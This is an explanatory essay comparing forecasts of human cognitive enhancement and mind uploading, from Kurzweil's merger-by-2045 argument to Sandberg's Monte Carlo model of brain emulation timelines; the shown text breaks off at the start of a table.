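# When and for whom: forecasts of human cognitive enhancement and mind uploading

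## What is being forecast, and the routes to it

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's ability to think, learn or remember above the level it would otherwise have reached, by genetic, surgical, chemical or computational means. Mind uploading, which researchers call whole brain emulation, means running a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain, so that it behaves as that brain would. Nobody has yet uploaded a person, and no treatment makes a healthy adult dramatically smarter. Engineers, roboticists and novelists have written about the prospect since the 1960s, and forecasters disagree about when it will happen and how many people it will reach.

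The first volunteer could be uploaded decades before most people who want the procedure can have it. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do) show how wide such a gap can be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, the median was 2116. Some of that gap probably comes from the wording of the questions, since framing alone moves such answers by ten to fifteen years. The answers also date from 2023, and prediction markets now put AGI in the 2030s. Still, a forecast gap of 69 years between a capability and its full use is a good reason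 to distrust any single date for "enhancement".

Widespread uplift is a future in which most people who want enhancement get it within a few years of one another. In a few-first scenario, a small number of people get it long before the rest, if the rest ever do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of widespread uplift, bases his case for broad access on falling prices. In remarks collected on the page *Ray Kurzweil*, he points out that computer systems once exclusive to governments now cost a small subscription fee and have users all over the world. Brain surgery and gene editing may or may not follow the same price curve as software.

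### The routes

External tools change the brain only through what a person learns by using them, and they work for any living adult. Kurzweil told Fortune, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), that smartphones are already "brain extenders", even without a physical connection. Others think this definition is far too loose. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay that compares the routes, dismisses note-taking software and language models as ways to produce people of exceptional ability, along with drugs and brain training. The objection to tools is that nobody can observe or describe the core activity of thinking well enough to improve it from outside. The disagreement affects the forecasts because, on a loose enough definition, widespread uplift has already happened.

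Embryo selection and germline editing change the genome from which a brain grows. In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose among embryos by polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Germline editing alters the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that give rise to one, so the whole body inherits the change. Neither method can enhance people already born, and a child born this way takes about two decades to grow up.

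On paper, raising a genome's score by 10 standard deviations should raise IQ by about 50 points. Benson-Tilsen notes that existing scores explain more than 12% of the variance in measured IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or about one third, so a gain of 10 standard deviations in the score predicts a gain of about 3.3 standard deviations in IQ. This estimate assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up linearly far outside the range anyone has measured. Choosing among a handful of embryos would raise the score by far less than 10 standard deviations. A gain that large would take heavy editing or repeated rounds of selection on cells in a laboratory, and biologists do not yet know how to make sure that such a cell develops into a healthy baby.

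Gene editing could in principle work on adults, if doctors could deliver the edits to enough brain cells. Benson-Tilsen optimistically guesses that the gain would be at most 2 or 3 standard deviations. The gain would be limited because many of the relevant genes are inactive by adulthood, the periods in which a child's brain learns most easily have passed, and many cells would never receive the edits.

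A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. It adds a channel to the brain while leaving the existing circuitry mostly in place, and surgeons can implant one in a living adult. The obvious limit is the number of connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, by Benson-Tilsen's count, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record. The software is also a problem, because no programmer knows what a computer should send back to a brain to make it think better. Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, nonetheless expects links between the neocortex (the outer sheet of the brain, which handles reasoning and language) and cloud computers in the 2030s. The hardware proposed in the Fortune interview was a swarm of devices the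 size of blood cells that would travel to the brain through the bloodstream, but nobody has built such a device.

Whole brain emulation produces a second, digital version of a brain rather than improving the biological one. Its owner could then run the digital version faster, copy it or edit it. Emulation could start from an adult brain, but the only scanning methods with enough resolution destroy the tissue. It is also harder than the other routes because they all modify a working human brain, while an emulation may do nothing useful until scanning, modelling and computing all work together.

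### What an emulation has to copy

Neurons are the cells that carry signals through the brain, mostly as brief electrical pulses called spikes. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to produce a spike. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them.

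A connectome records which cells connect, but it leaves out much of what determines how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. Those properties depend on molecules that electron microscopes mostly don't show. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, calls inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

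The brain also rewires itself with use, as synapses strengthen or weaken according to their recent activity and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Learning and memory depend on the rules that govern these changes, called plasticity or update rules. A model with the right connections but frozen synapses might reproduce a few moments of a person's thought, but it could not retain any memory of a conversation until the next day. Neuroscientists know far more about what happens inside a neuron in under a second than about the slower processes. Benson-Tilsen regards this as a central weakness of the emulation route, because thinking needs the slow processes as well.

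To scan a brain, technicians fix it with chemicals that hold its structure in place, remove it, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and it preserves molecular labels that electron microscopy loses. Both methods are called destructive scanning because they end the biological life of the brain. A laboratory can take as long as it needs to scan dead tissue, but recordings of activity have to come from a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-neuron recording across a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. For a human upload, the missing component values would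 therefore have to come largely from the structure.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by the researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. An emulation matches a brain's outputs by carrying out the same internal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation matches the outputs but may not reproduce the processes that cause them, so a model that behaves convincingly may not be an emulation.

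Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would have the memory or report that it had none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because the text contains far too little information to work out the state of the diarist's brain. Companies already sell chatbots built from a customer's own writing, which count as simulations under the definitions used here, though at least one app markets this as uploading.

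Zanichelli and colleagues also set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation at all. They grade models on features such as the accuracy of the connections, the variety of cell types, plasticity and timing, and they reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. A model can meet the minimum without being faithful, because faithfulness depends on how closely its predictions match the living animal. The biggest open question is what the "chosen level of detail" must be. Neurons and synapses may be enough, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, supporting cells and the states of individual molecules. Only experiments can settle this, and much of the spread in forecast dates for uploading comes from different guesses about the answer.

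### Where the ideas came from

The research programme behind external tools goes back to *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office. Engelbart, an engineer, wanted to increase people's ability to understand and solve complex problems by improving the whole system of a trained person and their artifacts, language and methods. In an imagined example, an architect works at a screen three feet on a side while a computer "clerk" redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart thought it unlikely that native intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness, though most later writers on enhancement assume that it is.

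The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic description of uploading in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program that models it, and tunes the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The patient can press a button to let the program stand in for the living cells, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes that layer and moves down to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. The patient can then think a thousand times faster or have copies made.

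Moravec forecast when computers would be powerful enough to match a human brain, but not when the uploading operation would be possible. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that a whole brain would need 10 trillion instructions per second, which a supercomputer would reach in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The scanning is the weak part of his account. It assumes instruments that can follow the pulses among neurons throughout a layer of living human brain, and human recordings today still come from tiny volumes of tissue in clinical settings.

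*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, brought these lines of thought together. It listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do so, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought that what he called Intelligence Amplification was very likely an easier route than AI research, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast covers all four routes, so a superhuman machine would fulfil it even if human brains stayed unchanged. Many later dates given for "the Singularity" are ambiguous in the same way.

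### Consciousness and the dates

"Uplift" comes from science fiction, where it means raising an animal species to something like human intelligence. When futurists write of an uplift of human consciousness, they usually mean a combination of greater intelligence, a wider or richer awareness, and often moral growth. Goertzel and Montes (2024), in *The Consciousness Explosion*, write of an "Experiential Singularity" and urge people to develop their compassion and ethics as fast as their technology. Kurzweil writes of expanding intelligence and consciousness together, and told the radio programme Science Friday that the Singularity means being able to shift awareness between the brain and the cloud.

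Nearly all the dated claims concern abilities that someone could test, such as holding a conversation that passes for human, scoring higher on an intelligence test, or predicting the activity of a recorded brain. There is no agreed measure of consciousness, so nobody could check a forecast that it will rise by a given year. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey. A forecast of uploading could therefore come true while people still disagree about whether the upload feels anything or is the same person.

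### The main positions

Several forecasts are conditional on something else happening first, usually in AI. A commenter under the forum essay *Biological superintelligence* says the general consensus is that neither uploading nor good brain extensions will arrive before AGI, but admits to having no citations. Some writers fear superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and want smarter people to exist before anyone builds it. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes enhancing researchers slowly, and only as far as they need to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Benson-Tilsen has the same purpose but aims higher, for many people 7 standard deviations above the mean, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births.

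| Position | Date | Reach | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people merge with machines | Brain–cloud links in the 2030s, full merger by 2045 | Most of humanity | Computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper |
| Uploading comes through steady engineering | Around mid-century or later | Usually left open | Scanning, modelling and hardware each need decades of work |
| AI comes first | Soon after AGI or superintelligence | Depends on who controls the AI | AI would do the research much faster than people can |
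| Genetically enhanced people come first | A generation after the methods work, if governments hold AI back | Some children at first | Polygenic scores already predict part of measured intelligence |
| A few uploads, many copies | Whenever uploading first works | A small number of originals | Copying a working upload costs far less than scanning another brain |
| Very late or never | A century away, or not at all | Few or none of those now alive | The necessary detail may be too fine to scan, or impossible to reproduce in software |

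## Most people merge with machines by 2045

Kurzweil has barely changed his dates in two decades. In 1999 he forecast human-level AI by 2029, and in 2005 he added that the Singularity would follow around 2045. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex to computers in the cloud. Those computers would run "virtual neurons" as extra layers on top of the brain's own, which he thinks would allow more abstract thought. By the time the links exist, Kurzweil writes, the non-biological part of a connected mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. He expects it to have millions of times the capacity by 2045.

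These multiples measure computing power, and nobody knows how much smarter a person would become with a million times more of it. The multiples also vary. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes a version in which merging multiplies intelligence a billionfold by the same year. His description of the event can also vary between interviews. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is not a merger. The 2024 book is clearer, and the claim worth testing is that by 2045 most people will do much of their thinking on hardware outside their heads.

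Recent advances in AI have not led Kurzweil to bring his dates forward. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed on the page *Ray Kurzweil*, he called 2045 a conservative estimate. That October, he told an audience that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s, and compared the result to having a phone in your brain (MIT SHASS, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, 2025). In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that hopes to put nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and is still experimenting on mice. He said at the announcement that the ultimate aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain (Oreskovic, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, 2026).

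In an October 2024 podcast, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a friend and business partner of Kurzweil, asked him why the Singularity would not come until 2045 if AI reaches human level in 2029. Kurzweil replied that he expects fast exponential growth but no sudden explosion, and that the Singularity is something that happens to people, who will by then have merged with the machines. In la Repubblica's *Today everyone talks about AI* (2024), he attributed the gap to the time biotechnology and nanotechnology need to mature.

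Unlike Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for AI, his 2045 forecast depends on progress in biology and very small machines. The 2029 date no longer looks extreme. He notes that AI experts surveyed in 2018 predicted about 2060, while forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting 2029 by May 2022. But even if he is exactly right about AI, that will be weak evidence that he is right about brain links.

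### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from a chart of how much computing a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. In 1939 the best machine performed about 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar. In 2024 an Nvidia chip performed half a trillion, about 70 quadrillion times as many, which amounts to 56 doublings in 85 years. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, through a world war, several recessions and several complete changes of hardware.

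He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. In its broadest form it covers all evolution, from the first cells to the microchip, with each stage supplying better tools for the next. The forecasts depend only on a narrower claim about information technology, which Kurzweil (2001) expresses as a small model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, and that better computers help engineers learn faster, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = bV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is exponential growth.

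The 2001 essay then added spending on computers, which was also growing exponentially, to the model. This makes the growth rate itself rise, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil thought the data fit this pattern, with a doubling time of three years before 1950, two years until 1966 and one year by 2001.

Computing growth has fit a simple exponential better than an accelerating one. The 2024 book puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, longer than the figure for 2001. The essay projected that $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, its estimate for one human brain, by around 2023. By Kurzweil's later figures, $1,000 bought about a fortieth of that in 2024. He would add that software has also improved, so the hardware chart understates what a dollar buys.

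At the current doubling time of sixteen months, a fortyfold shortfall delays the date by about seven years, and a tenfold error in estimating how much computing a brain needs moves it by only four or five. This tolerance for error is a strength of the method, but it applies only to things that are doubling.

Critics usually object that exponential growth stops, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil agrees that this is true of any single technology, which follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as it reaches its physical limits. But he claims that a new technology then takes over. Computing has gone from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and growth continued each time. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next.

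Four successful handovers in one industry are decent evidence about that industry but weaker evidence for a law. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. The chart leaves these out because it plots only the best machine available at each date. Also, in some fields no successor took over. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century and then stopped because too few people would pay for faster ones, even though they were physically possible.

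### From chips to genomes and brains

Kurzweil's forecast that cheap computing will lead to better brains depends on biology improving along the same kind of curve as computing. He told O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, that "everything is ultimately becoming information technology". He argues that once biologists can read DNA as data, medicine will start to improve as fast as computing.

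His favourite example is the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years. By his account, it had sequenced only 1% of the genome after seven years, and critics declared it impossible. But the amount sequenced was doubling every year, so the project was on schedule, because seven more doublings would take it past 100%. At a constant pace, the remaining 99% would have taken almost 700 more years.

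The arithmetic is right, and it shows why a technology shouldn't be dismissed just because it has done very little so far. The reasoning worked for the genome because its length is known, every stretch of it requires the same operation, and better machines could do that operation faster. Kurzweil also told O'Keefe in 2007 that humanity was near the 1% moment in technological growth as a whole. Seven annual doublings from there would have ended in 2014, but nobody can say what should have been complete by then, because technology has no total length. Linking a neocortex to the cloud presents the same problem. Nobody knows whether that project is at 1% or at a millionth of 1%, a difference of about twenty doublings.

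He based his forecast for the link's hardware on the trend in miniaturisation. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, and he expected robots the size of blood cells by about 2030. At that rate, a device one millimetre wide in 2001 would be about six micrometres wide thirty years later, slightly narrower than a red blood cell. The calculation doesn't show how a device that small would get power, find the right neuron, or stay in the brain for years without causing a stroke.

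The date of the Singularity itself depends even less on biology. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the argument of the 2005 book, concludes that 2045 comes largely from extrapolating hardware and a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. If so, 2045 was originally a forecast of when computing would become overwhelmingly plentiful. Kurzweil's picture of the future requires the merger to be possible by then, but the calculation gives no independent reason to think it will be.

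### Why everyone would get it

Kurzweil's case for widespread uplift follows from the same law. The first versions of an information technology are expensive and work badly, so only the rich buy them. By the time a product works well, it is also cheap, because the same improvements raise its quality and lower its price. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalls that in 2005 very few people had phones (he must mean smartphones) and the phones did very little. He says that when he now asks an audience who has a phone with them, every hand goes up.

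Kurzweil expects unequal access to last ten or fifteen years. Smartphones took about that long to go from a novelty to something most of the world's people use, and the same gap separates the first brain links he forecasts for the 2030s from the full merger in 2045. He thinks the pattern will spread to physical goods, because more and more of their value will lie in information that costs almost nothing to copy, as happened when music went from records to files. His interviewer at la Repubblica objected that clothes have been cheap for years without reducing inequality. Kurzweil answered that a modern supermarket would have looked just as utopian to a hunter-gatherer, and that a universal basic income could provide a safety net from the 2030s.

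People would also have to want the link. Diamandis said that when he asks audiences whether they would connect their brains to the cloud, about 20% say yes. Kurzweil responds that people once said they wouldn't carry a phone everywhere. I think he is right to give such polls little weight, since people are bad at predicting whether they will use a product that doesn't exist yet.

The phone comparison is weaker in one respect, because a phone stays outside the body. A buyer who dislikes it can stop using it, and the manufacturer can sell it without first spending several years showing that it doesn't damage the brain. Cheap cloud computing would make the service affordable, but each customer would still need a physical connection to it. If a surgeon has to install that connection, the price depends on operating theatres and specialists' time. Kurzweil's forecast of near-universal access therefore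 depends on the robots in the capillaries, or something like them, because a device that people can swallow, inhale or inject could be mass-produced like computer chips.

### Merging as self-defence

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion from a much darker premise. In *The Merge* (2017), he reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075, and predicted that it would come sooner than most people think. He argued that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so people are safest if they and the machines become one team. Otherwise humans may turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.

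Altman also defines the merger much more loosely than Kurzweil does. It could involve electrodes in the brain, or everyone could become close friends with a chatbot. Altman thought it had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were steering what people did and felt. By that definition, most of humanity could merge without anyone becoming more intelligent, and Altman's complaint about a ruined attention span suggests that some people might become less intelligent.

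Since then Altman has backed the more literal version. The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* describes Merge Labs, a brain–computer interface startup with a reported valuation of $850 million before it had fully launched. OpenAI led an investment in the company in January 2026. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile blog post, argues that the prophecy has become a pitch to investors. Kurzweil now has a tie to a brain-interface company too. These ties give both men reasons beyond the evidence to sound confident, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

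People take in and give out information far more slowly than computers do. In the podcast with Diamandis, the figure mentioned for human communication was about 40 bits per second. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, has long argued that without a faster connection people will be unable to keep up with AI. Dazed's *Braaains* explains the hope behind projects like Neuralink by suggesting that connecting AI to human brains may be the only way to make sure it doesn't leave people behind.

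Kurzweil doesn't share the fear. He told la Repubblica that AI is not an alien invasion from Mars, and that people are building it to extend their brains as they once built tools to extend their muscles. He expects people to merge with machines because the technology will be cheap and useful. Altman and Musk think people should merge because they will otherwise lose to AI. Their argument is mainly about what people should do, and a strong reason to want the technology by a certain date is not evidence that it will be ready by then.

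The order of events matters much more to them than to Kurzweil. On his timetable, human-level AI arrives in 2029, the first links arrive some years later, and the merger is complete only in 2045. That gap is harmless if AI is an extension of humanity, but if AI is a rival, people spend up to sixteen years beside a superior competitor with no link or only an early one. An implant meant to keep people level with AI has to arrive before AI pulls ahead, and none of the three has given a convincing reason to expect that order.

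It is also unclear how much a link would help a person keep up. Kurzweil points out that neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and computers at several billion. A faster link doesn't speed up the neurons, so most of the added thinking would have to happen in the cloud. By his figures, the biological brain would supply less than a millionth of the merged mind's capacity in 2045. He expects people to experience the rest as their own thoughts, but someone who shares Musk's worry might reasonably ask whether the person would still be deciding anything.

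### Where the curve may not apply

Mitch Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, told O'Keefe that a religious impulse drives the whole outlook, and that Kurzweil is very good at having "a lot of curves that point up to the right". Kurzweil answered that his outlook is about mathematics. It is more useful to ask which steps towards a merger follow one of those curves than to argue about motives.

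Chips belong there because engineers can design one on a computer, manufacture it, measure it and start again, and a failure costs only money. Brain implants and nanorobots have to be tested in people. If a side effect takes five years to appear, researchers need five years to see it, however cheap computing becomes. In the 2001 model's terms, knowledge of what is safe in a brain grows with the number of patients and the time doctors have followed them, and only partly with V. If that knowledge arrives at a steady rate, dW/dt is constant and W grows linearly.

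In genetics, sequencing has advanced much faster than the ability to raise intelligence. Kurzweil cites a fall of about 99.997% in the cost of sequencing a human genome, or roughly 33,000-fold, which matches or exceeds the pace of his law of accelerating returns. Yet the polygenic scores built on this data still explain only a modest share of the variation in measured intelligence, and nobody has used them to make an adult smarter.

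Kurzweil replies that computers will replace the trials. He expects researchers to simulate cells, then organs and eventually the whole body, and to run trials digitally about 1,000 times faster than in people, so that a five-year trial would take less than two days. He adds that human trials are worse than most people realise, because they find the drug that suits the average patient and can miss harm to everyone else. His evidence that the change has started includes AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that went from the roughly 190,000 protein shapes known to science to more than 200 million in about a year, and Moderna's covid vaccine, which the company designed in two days with the help of AI tools.

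The vaccine supports his critics' case better than his own. Regulators authorised it about eleven months after those two days, and trials in people took up most of that time, even in an emergency. If computers had cut the design time to zero, the vaccine would have arrived two days earlier. Simulations could shorten the rest only if regulators trusted them in place of patients, and regulators can learn to trust them only by checking their predictions against a good deal of human data.

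That standard is especially hard to meet for a brain link. A digital trial would have to predict how a living brain changes over years as it exchanges signals with a very large number of devices. Those changes depend on plasticity and the slower processes inside neurons, which neuroscientists understand least. Anyone with such a model would already be well on the way to whole brain emulation, so the digital trials that are supposed to make the 2030s link possible may require a harder breakthrough than the link itself.

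Kurzweil's better reply is that human-level AI will speed up the biology too. He told la Repubblica that medical progress will accelerate once AGI arrives at the end of this decade, and in his 2001 essay he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. Such AI might invent better experiments, find safe designs with fewer failures, or build simulations that people can't. This is a serious argument, and it could rescue the 2045 date. But it now depends on what superhuman AI could do for neuroscience in sixteen years, and how much of the waiting it could remove, rather than on the price of computing continuing to fall for another twenty.

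## Uploading arrives around the middle of the century or later

Kurzweil extrapolates from one trend, the price of computing, and expects progress in biology to keep pace. Other forecasters divide uploading into separate engineering tasks and estimate when each will be finished. An emulation needs all of them, so its date depends on the last one to be finished. The central dates in these forecasts mostly fall between the late 2040s and the 2060s.

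Most forecasts of uploading build on a plan that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The engineers would need a list of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. If the list and rules were accurate, memory and reasoning should appear in the copy for the same reasons they appear in the original.

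This works only if engineers can stop at some level of detail and ignore everything finer, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A programmer can mimic an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the electrons in its circuits, but nobody can simulate turbulent water this way, because its smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if brains also lacked scale separation.

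Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from boxes that stand for whole mental functions down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, workshop participants tended to think an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two suspected that the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power a human brain would take and when $1 million would buy it. They used a slow trend from ordinary computers, in which computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years, and a fast one from supercomputers, in which it grew tenfold every 3.7 years.

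| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year, slow trend | Earliest year, fast trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Which neurons fire, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
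| 8 | Also proteins and the states they are in | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

Level 6 takes a thousand times more computing than level 5, which adds 11 years on the fast trend and 19 on the slow one. The date for level 5 differs by 35 years between the two trends, so the price forecast matters more than a thousandfold error in how much computing emulation needs. A billion-dollar project could start 11 or 19 years before a million-dollar one, depending on the trend, which brings even the slow date for level 5 forward to 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century.

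Those years apply only to the computers. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that computers will keep improving whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, because gamers and businesses pay for them. Microscopes and image-processing software depend on research grants. Hardly anyone outside brain emulation needs certain other tasks done, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or working out what a synapse does from a picture of it. Few researchers work on these tasks, and progress on them is the hardest to forecast.

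The roadmap nevertheless named raw computing power and money for automated scanning plants as the most likely obstacles. It also identified nothing that would stop a team from attempting to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. Eighteen years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of even a worm with 302 neurons. Computing power was clearly not the obstacle in that case, since a very modest computer could run one.

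### The latest of three dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into probabilities. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. Sandberg generated 100,000 imaginary histories. In each one, emulation arrives when the last of three things does:

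T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The hardware date is the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C, where M(t) is the computing that a dollar buys in year t, B is the project's budget for computing, and C is the computing that the brain requires. The date depends on three random draws. The first is the level of detail, which determines C and follows a bell curve centred near level 5 with a spread of about one level. The second is B, which lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with equal chances for each tenfold step. The third is the price curve M(t). Sandberg fitted each curve to a random resampling of historical data and gave it an S shape, so that progress eventually levels off.

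Sandberg calculated the other two dates, for scanning and neuroscience, from the same starting point. He assumed that researchers would move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort at some random time within 30 years of 2014. He estimated that scanning would then take about 10 years, give or take 10, by comparison with the Human Genome Project. His estimate for neuroscience has a much larger standard deviation, 30 years, because interpreting a scan is an open-ended problem, and researchers won't know which past projects it resembles until they have solved much of it.

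One run might draw level 5, which means the brain needs 10²² operations per second, and a budget of $32 million, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the roadmap's slow price trend instead of an S-curve. On that trend, $1 million buys enough computing in 2068. Computing per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, so a budget 32 times as large brings the date forward by about ten years, to 2058. If the industrial effort starts in 2029, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 22, the scanner is ready in 2041 and the neuroscience in 2051. The hardware comes last, so emulation arrives in 2058.

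Among the runs that succeed, the median date is 2064. A quarter of them succeed by 2053 and three quarters by 2080, but only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware arrives last in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. The 2064 figure comes from this model. The 2008 roadmap gives only "before mid-century", with no probability attached.

The median is also a conditional forecast, though people often quote it without the condition. Sandberg excluded the 20% of runs in which computing never becomes cheap enough. If those runs are included, only 40% of all runs succeed by 2064, and half by roughly 2070. He also assumed that the remaining scientific problems can be solved. If brains do something that computers can't, or if scans can't capture what matters, uploading will never arrive. Sandberg said nobody could estimate the chance of that.

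### Overshoot

The order in which the three things arrive affects how many people emulation would reach. Sandberg defined overshoot as the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of hardware can run when emulation first works. He chose a million dollars because an emulation starts to compete with a human worker at about that price.

In the run worked above, the computers arrive last and the first emulation takes the whole $32 million, so a million dollars buys 1/32 of an emulation. If neuroscience instead takes 50 years, emulation arrives in 2079, eleven years after a million dollars became enough to run one. By then, a million dollars runs about fifty emulations. The project could also use the spare computing to run one emulation much faster than a living brain.

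Overshoot cannot exceed one when hardware is the last requirement to be met. It reaches several billion in a quarter of the cases where scanning or neuroscience is last, but Sandberg doubted that such extreme results deserve much weight, because they require a surprisingly simple brain and decades of unused progress in computing.

The amount of warning also depends on the obstacle. If it is hardware, people will see working emulations of mice for years before anyone can afford a human one. If it is neuroscience, the field may seem stuck for decades and then succeed suddenly, with enough computers already in place for a large population of emulations. If scanning is the last technology to arrive, engineers might scan only a few brains and use them as templates for many emulations.

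Sandberg wrote that readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is useful because anyone can change a guess and see how the date changes. The starting date is the assumption that most needs changing today, because twelve of the thirty years have passed and nobody has begun an industrial effort to scan human brains. If the start is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining years, its average date moves from 2029 to 2035, and the scanning and neuroscience dates become later too.

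### Does computing stop getting cheaper?

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected on his blog Overcoming Bias that the S-curve makes the cost of computing fall to an absolute floor. Most of the curves in an early version of the model approached that floor by about 2040. A brain that needs more computing than the floor allows can then never run on a machine. Hanson called this "crazy implausible". It would mean that growing a mind out of proteins in a womb would remain the cheapest way to produce one for ages, although evolution seems to have left brains far from optimal. He also complained that the budget never grows, as if economic growth were about to stop.

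The complaint about budgets makes little difference while prices are still falling. If the economy grew by 3% a year for fifty years, the budget would grow to a little over four times its size, which would bring the hardware date forward by about four years on the roadmap's slow trend. If prices were near a floor, though, a fourfold increase in the budget could determine whether a brain ever becomes affordable.

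Hanson's main objection is strong if a fairly coarse model of the brain is enough, but weaker if an emulation has to track molecules. Molecules in a brain simply move, whereas a computer at level 10 would have to perform 10⁴³ operations per second to calculate their movement. So running a mind on even a very cheap computer could still cost more than running it on brain tissue.

Sandberg conceded that the floor was a pessimistic assumption, and his revised paper compares three versions of the price curve. Two are S-curves fitted to different historical data, and the third is an exponential that never levels off.

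| Price curve | Median date | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
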